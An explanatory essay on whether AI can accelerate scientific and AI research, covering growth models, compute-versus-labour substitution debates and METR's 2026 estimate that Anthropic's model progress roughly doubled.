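In 2023 a team led by Russell Funk at the University of Minnesota applied a citation-based index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from 1945 to 2010. A score of 1 means that none of the later work citing a paper also cites its predecessors, and a score of −1 means that all of it does. 虎嗅网 reports that average scores fell by 79 to 100%, depending on the field.

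Critics say that growing reference lists distort the index. Suppose that 60 later papers cite only the original paper, 20 cite both it and its predecessors, and 20 cite only its predecessors. The score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. If reference lists grow longer, 40 of the 60 might also cite a predecessor. The score then becomes (20 − 60)/100 = −0.4, although the original paper has not changed.

Missing data can have a similar effect. If a database lists no references for an old paper, it can't count later papers as citing those references, so any citation gives the old paper the maximum score of 1. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that such records, which are more common for older papers, explain the decline. Funk's team replied in 2025 that the decline remains after accounting for them.

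The absolute number of highly disruptive works is less disputed. It has stayed roughly constant for decades, according to 虎嗅网, which also reports that the number of papers doubles about every 12 years. At that rate, a constant number of breakthroughs would have shrunk by 98% as a share of all papers between 1945 and 2010. This could mean that breakthroughs take far more effort than they used to, or that scientists now publish many more minor papers for unrelated reasons, such as competition for jobs.

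### The case for a golden age

Smith, an economics writer, accepts that research had been slowing and argues that AI will reverse the slowdown for decades. Until this year, he writes, research depended on a limited supply of talented people. AI agents that can do research on their own remove this limit, because companies can run more of them by building more chips and data centres. The agents can work on many problems at once. They reach the research frontier almost immediately and can show human scientists where it is.

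The growth model supports part of this argument. A single jump in research effort raises growth only temporarily, but AI research effort could keep rising as long as the supply of chips does. Sales of AI computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If total research effort grew at that rate and r were a third, technology would eventually improve by about 36% a year instead of 1.5%. Growth would slow again once the supply of computing power stopped rising so quickly.

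An improvement of 36% a year across the whole economy is hard to believe. The model produces this figure by treating an AI agent as a complete substitute for a researcher who also has a laboratory, materials and patients to study. Past research budgets paid for all of these, but more chips would add only thinking, so a shortage of laboratories, materials and patients would probably stop such growth before diminishing returns did.

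Smith's evidence that the golden age has begun comes mostly from companies. He cites results from six drug-development partnerships that Anthropic announced in October, including about 35,000 antibody designs, but these are largely preclinical. He calls such examples very preliminary and says AI may eventually face diminishing returns too.

Agrawal and colleagues expect a more limited role for AI. They treat it as a search tool that helps human researchers more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where few observations contradict existing theories. A better search tool would raise the constant c in the growth formula. Like a jump in effort, this would speed up progress for a while and leave technology permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but the growth rate would return to its old value unless the tools kept improving.

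### Diminishing returns in AI software

Progress in AI research could increase research effort more directly than progress in any other field, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Acceleration through this loop without additional hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how far it could go.

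They imagine that an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. In their model, research effort combines cognitive labour L with experiment compute C:

S = L^α × C^(1−α)

They hold C constant and assume that L grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Only the share α of effort then grows with progress, so r becomes λα/β. Their central values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give r = 1.2.

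#### Estimating the returns

Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of r from Epoch AI's figures for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then make five adjustments to the 1.4 figure.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
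| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute would no longer grow | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger hardware for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Earlier progress would have used up some of the easy improvements | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the starting point only because large adjustments nearly cancel out. The doubling in the first adjustment is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With 1.7, the same steps would give an r of about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

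#### The distance to a ceiling

Software can't improve forever, since no program will let a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden estimate the remaining room for improvement by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume training the first AI able to take over the research would need about 10²⁸ operations. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, so training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. Allowing for uncertainty, they use a range of 100 to 1 million times.

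Davidson and Houlden think another factor of 10,000 to 10 billion might be possible beyond that. People spend much of their lives on things unrelated to their work, and they die having learned from only a tiny fraction of the data that might be useful to them. The brain's signals also travel slowly. Davidson and Houlden multiplied the estimated gains from overcoming such limits to get an upper figure of 10¹⁴, then reduced it to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains might overlap.

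Together, the two ranges imply a ceiling between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times the efficiency of the first fully automated system. At the recent rate of tenfold a year from hardware and software combined, a gain of that size would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress. Any such ceiling would be a hard limit for a given type of hardware, but nobody knows where it is. The largest measured gain cited is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, far below even the lowest estimate.

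#### The forecast

Replacing the researchers would speed up software progress immediately. Five surveyed AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster. Davidson and Houlden assume a speedup of 2 to 32 times for software alone, with a median of 8. The median is lower than the 15 their formula gives, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

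One estimate gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of AI progress means the amount recently made in a year through both better software and more computing power. In this estimate, software accounts for half of that progress, so three years of AI progress would require six years of software progress.

With the median values, most of the gain comes from the initial jump rather than from acceleration. Software that improves eight times as fast for a year produces four years of overall progress, even at a constant pace. The feedback loop shortens each doubling by only about 3% at first. In the model, r also falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. It drops from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the distance, and progress then begins to slow. To make ten years of progress in one, software would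 have to improve 20 times as fast on average, which would require a much larger initial jump, a higher r, or both.

Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Some of their assumptions, such as that no new chips are added, probably make the forecast too low. In a version where AI takes over research gradually and computing power grows for five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Other assumptions raise the forecast, such as that the company never pauses to check whether its new systems are safe. Erdil and Barnett, whose work the paper cites, doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

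Under the formula, cognitive labour can also replace compute fairly easily. With α = 0.5, a company that lost three quarters of its experiment compute could compensate with four times as much cognitive labour. But if some ideas can be tested only by training a large model, no amount of extra thinking would make up for the lost compute, and progress would slow long before the software reached its ceiling.

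## How far thinking can replace testing

Butter and margarine are substitutes, because a baker who runs short of one can use more of the other. Left and right shoes are complements. A shop with ten left shoes can sell only ten pairs, even if it has a thousand right ones. Many inputs fall somewhere between the two. A farmer who loses some land can make up part of the lost wheat by watering the remaining land more, but can't grow wheat with water alone.

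Thinking can probably replace some testing, but not all of it. A researcher who plans carefully may need fewer experiments, though it is unclear how many experiments planning can save. The question matters most in AI research, where extra thinking could produce better AI, which could then contribute more thinking. Most attempts to answer the question concern that field.

### A formula for two inputs

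Let C be experiment compute, L cognitive labour and Y the pace of progress, with each equal to 1 today. Economists often use the formula

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, whereas Davidson and Houlden used it for the weight on cognitive labour. The exponent ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is 1, the two add up, like butter and margarine. As ρ approaches minus infinity, the scarcer input alone determines output, as with left and right shoes.

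The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per worker. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which applies the formula to labour markets, follows the usual convention that the inputs are gross substitutes if σ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes C^α × L^(1−α), which Davidson and Houlden used in their forecast.

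Now suppose compute stays at 1 while cognitive labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the pace of progress approaches a ceiling of

Y = α^(1/ρ)

The table shows the speedup for α = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 900 times as much thinking | A million times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
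| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The first row is Amdahl's law. With ρ = −1 and C = 1, the formula becomes 1/(α + (1 − α)/L), which describes a project that needs a fixed amount of testing no matter how good the thinking is. Further down the table, better thinking makes up for more of the missing tests.

The ceiling also depends on α, which should equal compute's share of research spending if companies minimise their costs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If the rest is compute, α is about two thirds rather than a half, and the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2.

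### The argument for a low ceiling

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson reconstructed their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), roughly as follows:

1. Progress in AI software needs both thinking and experiments that use a lot of computing power.
2. The two are complements, with a ρ of about −0.4, like labour and capital in American manufacturing.
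3. During a software intelligence explosion, the amount of computing power is fixed.
4. So progress can never become more than about six times as fast as it is today.
5. Ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last.
6. So progress slows down again once it gets close to the ceiling.

The estimated σ for manufacturing is 0.7, which gives a ceiling of about 5. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings from 2 to 102.

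Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by only a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling of six, but the true ceiling could be lower just as easily as higher.

Studies over longer periods tend to find a ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks instead of decades. That seems optimistic if they need experiments to find out which new methods work, since those experiments would use the same scarce compute.

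#### Smarter choice of experiments

The economic estimates measure what happens when a company hires more workers, but AIs doing research could also be smarter and faster. In a survey mentioned in Forethought's note, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times.

These are guesses, but they fit what good judgement can do in a laboratory. Someone who picks better experiments and stops unpromising ones early gets more out of the same computing time. But the gains reported for self-driving laboratories were mostly measured against choosing experiments at random. AI companies already employ people who choose much better than that, so they may gain less.

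#### Smaller experiments

Davidson objects to the third premise, arguing that progress depends on the number of experiments, which can grow even when computing power doesn't. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow during a software intelligence explosion.

A sceptic can reply that the only experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. If each takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run only 100 at a time, however efficient its algorithms are. Some ideas seem to need large experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves performance greatly at high training compute but relatively little at low. A laboratory that ran only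 small experiments might have overlooked it.

Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is strong evidence against the extreme view that the number of such experiments alone determines how fast algorithms improve. It is weaker evidence against a milder version of that view, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have made up for some of the lost experiments. Part of the measured improvement may also have come from the larger training runs themselves.

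Progress made while computing power was growing may be a poor guide to what would happen if that growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers have had little reason to look for algorithms that work best at small scale. With fixed compute, developers might choose to improve a smaller model, so that every efficiency gain reduced the compute their experiments needed. They would lose whatever extra ability a larger model has.

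#### Other routes to better AI

Under the formula, research can progress only as fast as its most limited input allows. Davidson thinks there may be several separate routes to progress, and that only one has to work. Researchers might, for example, improve the software that lets a model use tools, or have models generate better training data. Compute would limit progress only if it limited every route.

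Some of them may be short, though. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If these run at 50% of the best possible efficiency, thinking can at most double their efficiency. Amdahl's law also limits the gain if a system has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve holds it back.

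#### Davidson's own estimate

Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited, maximally intelligent AI researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. With α = 0.5, a maximum speedup of at least thirtyfold means ρ is roughly −0.2 or higher, so Davidson's preferred range is −0.2 to 0. The argument depends mostly on these plausibility judgments, which rest on intuition and conversations with AI researchers. Someone who finds a sixfold maximum believable would get a ρ of about −0.4 from the same calculation.

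Davidson also suggests that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little in the early stages of an explosion. In the table, though, 900 times as much thinking makes progress 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 30 times as fast at 0. Overall, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

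### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour, a company with a σ of 1 will use ten times as much compute per employee, and a company with a higher σ will use even more.

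Their first model assumes that the total compute available for research is what matters. It gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, a company would respond to a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute by using 380 times as much per employee. On this estimate, compute and labour replace each other easily, so a shortage of compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

The second model instead uses the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used for training. Training runs grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. This model gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which thinking can't replace experiments at all.

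The two results lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, research can accelerate itself as long as r, the number of doublings in technology for each doubling of research effort, is also above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each advance made the next one easier, in which case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

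The data can't show which model is right. Compute became cheaper, training runs grew and companies hired more people at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change caused which. With so few observations, the answer depends on whether the analysis adjusts for the size of training runs.

The figures for research compute are also mostly assumed. According to one news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their second model, although the model is meant to show how companies adjust that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final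 training runs. The two ratios of research to training compute differ by a factor of 27, although the sources may define the categories differently.

Whitfill and Wu say their results hold up in several alternative analyses. But when they calculated the price of compute another way, the first model's σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. So even the more optimistic model doesn't reliably rule out a compute bottleneck.

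Forecasters have had to pick a value for ρ anyway. Davidson and Houlden assumed 0. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, so extra thinking would not speed it up.

### How much a better model adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach. They doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining human researchers, AI and experiments, and argue that it is enough to measure how much research effort rises when models improve. Progress accelerates without additional people or chips if

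(return to research) × (effect of better models on research effort) × (effect of better software on models) > 1

They put r, the return to research, at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the next doubling to come as quickly as the last, those points have to double research effort, so each one must add about 15%.

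The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain.

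They admit that the comparison with 15% is fragile. One of the estimates they list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough for acceleration. A faster rise in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

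The gain per point is also likely to change. It has probably been rising, since early language models were almost useless to researchers and recent ones are helpful. It could fall if AI produces ideas faster than the company can test them. Two of the co-authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

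Another difficulty is that thinking may not be a single input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks left to humans limit progress if AI only does more work per unit of compute, and a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks if only the share grows.

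Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, and progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations. The model describes only when AI thinking can replace human thinking and leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of experiments could still stop the acceleration in those simulations. This is one reason the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

### The slow corporation

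Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* explores how far thinking can replace testing through a thought experiment about three AI companies with the same total amount of computing but very different amounts of thinking.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
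| Quality of staff | All like today's median | Mixed | All world-class |
| Total computing, in years of one H100 chip | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, and so experience 50 years in each calendar year. Its chips would not run any faster, so a one-month training run would feel to its researchers like a wait of about four years. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any advantage or disadvantage in how long a single calculation can run.

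They guess that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. Going from the normal to the automated company is a similar step with an even larger increase in staff, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks the slow company would be held back badly but the automated one would gain little has to explain why more thinking would stop helping at just today's level.

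The formula offers one explanation. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, a company with 50 times less thinking progresses 14 times more slowly, but one with 50 times more progresses only 3.5 times faster. The slowdown and speedup are equal only when ρ is 0, and each is then a factor of seven. Expecting symmetry, as in the thought experiment, therefore comes close to assuming that ρ is 0.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider this objection, using the example of a wheat farmer who would suffer badly from having 100 times less water but gain little from 100 times more. A company that balances its spending on staff and compute might be in the same position. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the compute available for AI research has grown more than 10 million-fold since 2012 and more compute has not stopped helping. AI companies also can't hire researchers who think 50 times faster,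 so their mix of staff and compute may be far from ideal.

That growth took 12 years, however, and researchers adapted their methods and enlarged their models along the way. It shows that a field can use far more compute when it has time to adjust, but no AI company has had the chance to test whether a field could use far more thinking with the same compute.

Greenblatt and Lifland's strongest reply is to imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly. The aliens could make the same symmetry argument, and they would be wrong to expect little benefit from thinking at our speed. Without evidence about where the returns start to fall, we can't rule out that we are making the same mistake. This is a good reason to be uncertain about the ceiling, but it doesn't establish a twentyfold speedup.

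### Experiments that could settle it

A company could measure how well thinking replaces testing by giving its research teams random amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues propose such an experiment, and Whitfill and Wu planned to run their own randomised trials. Random assignment would solve the main problem with the historical data, because cheaper chips and larger models would affect all teams equally.

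The differences between teams would have to be large. The table shows the speedup the formula predicts for a team with more cognitive labour and the same compute, again with α = 0.5.

| Cognitive labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |

Doubling a team's labour would reveal almost nothing about ρ, because the predictions for different values of ρ differ by less than the ordinary variation between teams. A hundredfold increase would separate them clearly. A company could not hire that many people for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute. The result would then apply to those agents, and if they kept producing the same ideas, ρ would look lower than it would for a more varied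 group of researchers.

The easiest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could give a rough idea of α, but would help estimate ρ only if managers could tell a 38% gain from a 41% gain.

In a second experiment, an AI company could test whether small experiments are enough to find ideas that work at full size. Two groups of teams would get the same total compute, but one could run experiments only at a ten-thousandth of the size of the largest training run, while the other could go up to a hundredth. The company would then try each group's best ideas at full size. If the ideas from small experiments worked just as well, the number of near-frontier experiments would not limit progress much, and Whitfill and Wu's first model would be closer to the truth. Only a few companies have enough chips for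 the full-size runs, and they would have to take computing time away from their next product.

Outside researchers can run cheaper versions with small models. METR (2026) compared the returns to spending on people and on AI agents, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A contest like this is a good way to measure how much thinking can achieve with small experiments, but it can't show whether the improvements would work in a model thousands of times larger.

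## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI research is closer to heavy automation than any other field that depends on a scarce physical input. Its scarce input is computing power, which is easy to count in chips, hours or dollars. If a shortage of experiments limits automated research, AI companies should be among the first to notice. In 2026 they began to publish records of their own research and to let outsiders examine it.

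### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, a team from METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time throughout that period. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

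METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At its old pace, Anthropic would have needed almost two years to make the last year's progress.

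The interval understates the uncertainty, because other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Outsiders can't easily see the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from Anthropic's public models could also be explained by a single large improvement, its Mythos model, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

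Anthropic's public report in August gave a similar estimate, describing a large speedup from AI that fell short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 using figures from the private version of the report.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic sped up to 1.9 times its old pace, and would have reached about 1.2 times without AI. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

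Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it could speed up other developers. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

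*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding in METR's assessment for judging whether compute limits research, but it is also one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

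Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Researchers improve a model's software, but its capability also depends on the computing power that goes into training it. Suppose that software efficiency used to double s times a year and training compute c times a year, so overall progress was s + c doublings a year. To double that total while c stays the same, software has to improve at a rate of

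2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

Software must improve at 2 + c/s times its old rate. If training compute supplied a third of the earlier progress, c/s is a half and the multiple is 2.5. If it supplied half, the multiple is 3. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour L and experiment compute C matter equally, so software progress is proportional to √(L × C). If AI does not change the growth of C, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

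The squaring magnifies any error in the original measurement. The table shows the same calculation for several of METR's figures, assuming AI caused all of the acceleration and training compute accounted for between a third and a half of earlier progress.

| Acceleration of overall progress | Acceleration of software progress | Increase in labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's analyses) | 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
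| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's analyses) | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

Diminishing returns raise the requirement further, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to maintain the faster pace. Cotra thinks the necessary increase may be about tenfold after several months of this, though it could be substantially higher or lower.

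A tenfold increase in this sense is worth more than having ten times as many employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold increase as being as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings, without help from AI.

Cotra notes that a tenfold increase is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own gain at about 12 times. But people are poor judges of this. In an earlier METR study, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

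#### An estimate from lines of code

Kwa (2026), also at METR, estimated the gain in labour from code output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff produced 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work are equally important, an eightfold increase in code alone multiplies their output by √8, or about 2.8.

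This result depends little on how easily code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for total code to rise eightfold. The time saved makes them 2.75 times as productive. If code replaces other work very easily, researchers will code almost all day, and AI need only have made coding 4.2 times as fast to explain the extra code. They then become 3.1 times as productive.

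The eightfold figure is less reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls it almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and it lets people write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI-assisted code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, a rough figure from an earlier METR trial, Kwa's more detailed model gives a gain of only 1.8 to 2.1 times.

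Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5-fold, far below Cotra's tenfold. Both can be partly right, because Kwa used data from the spring and counted only AI's help with code. But that would require AI to have become much more useful to researchers within a few months.

### The case that compute grew too

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI has not changed how fast experiment compute grows. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand experiment compute. When researchers produce more ideas worth testing, the chips used to test them become more valuable.

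Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45. Suppose AI multiplies labour by K and the company multiplies experiment compute by x, both relative to what they would have been without AI. The progress that one more chip adds is then proportional to

(K/x)^0.55

This is higher than before as long as x is smaller than K. So if the price of chips and the value of progress haven't changed, the company should expand its compute until x equals K. Software progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. Measured in doublings, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%.

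METR credits 80% of the acceleration to AI. If this split is applied to that 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the total acceleration and experiment compute for 36%. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can run far more experiments without enlarging its training runs.

If Tadepalli is right, the increase in labour must also be much smaller than Cotra thinks. If compute grows in step with labour, software progress that is 2.5 times as fast needs only 2.5 times as much labour, instead of 6.25 times. Kwa's central estimate is also 2.5 times. By Cotra's first step, software progress at that speed would make overall progress 1.75 to 2 times as fast as before, close to what METR measured. The match may be a coincidence, since the estimates cover different months, but the measurements can be explained without a tenfold gain in labour.

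#### Where the two readings differ

The difference between Cotra's exponent of 0.5 and Tadepalli's of 0.55 matters little. They disagree mainly about how much experiment compute Anthropic added because of AI, which depends on how easily it could get more.

A company that wants more compute for experiments has to buy chips or divert them from training and serving customers, and the cost probably rises as it adds more. AI would supply 80% of the combined gain only if compute grew about twofold while labour grew tenfold. Tadepalli calculates that compute would grow by this amount if each doubling made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary.

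*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If Anthropic's experiment compute would have grown fourfold in a year anyway, matching a tenfold gain in labour would take 40 times as much compute as a year earlier, which is hard to believe when chips, memory and power are all scarce. Matching a 2.5-fold gain would take a tenfold increase in compute, which Anthropic could manage if experiments used a small share of its chips at the start of the year. Full adjustment is therefore much more plausible if AI's effect on labour is modest.

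The readings also differ in what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain, including the part due to the extra chips. METR may have counted it this way. Separating the two parts matters to anyone who wants to slow AI research, and Tadepalli takes the distinction as a reason to favour regulations that restrict research compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI made labour 2.5 times as productive but a rule kept experiment compute on its old path, software progress would be only 1.7 times as fast.

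### What the companies have counted

Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats this as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how much AI research AI does and how well people oversee its agents. Deciding between Cotra and Tadepalli, though, would require knowing how experiment compute changed over the year, which a snapshot can't show.

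In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.14 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day worked by its research staff, according to *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026). One agent per researcher, running day and night, would produce a ratio of 3. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the ratio measures running time rather than discoveries or successful experiments.

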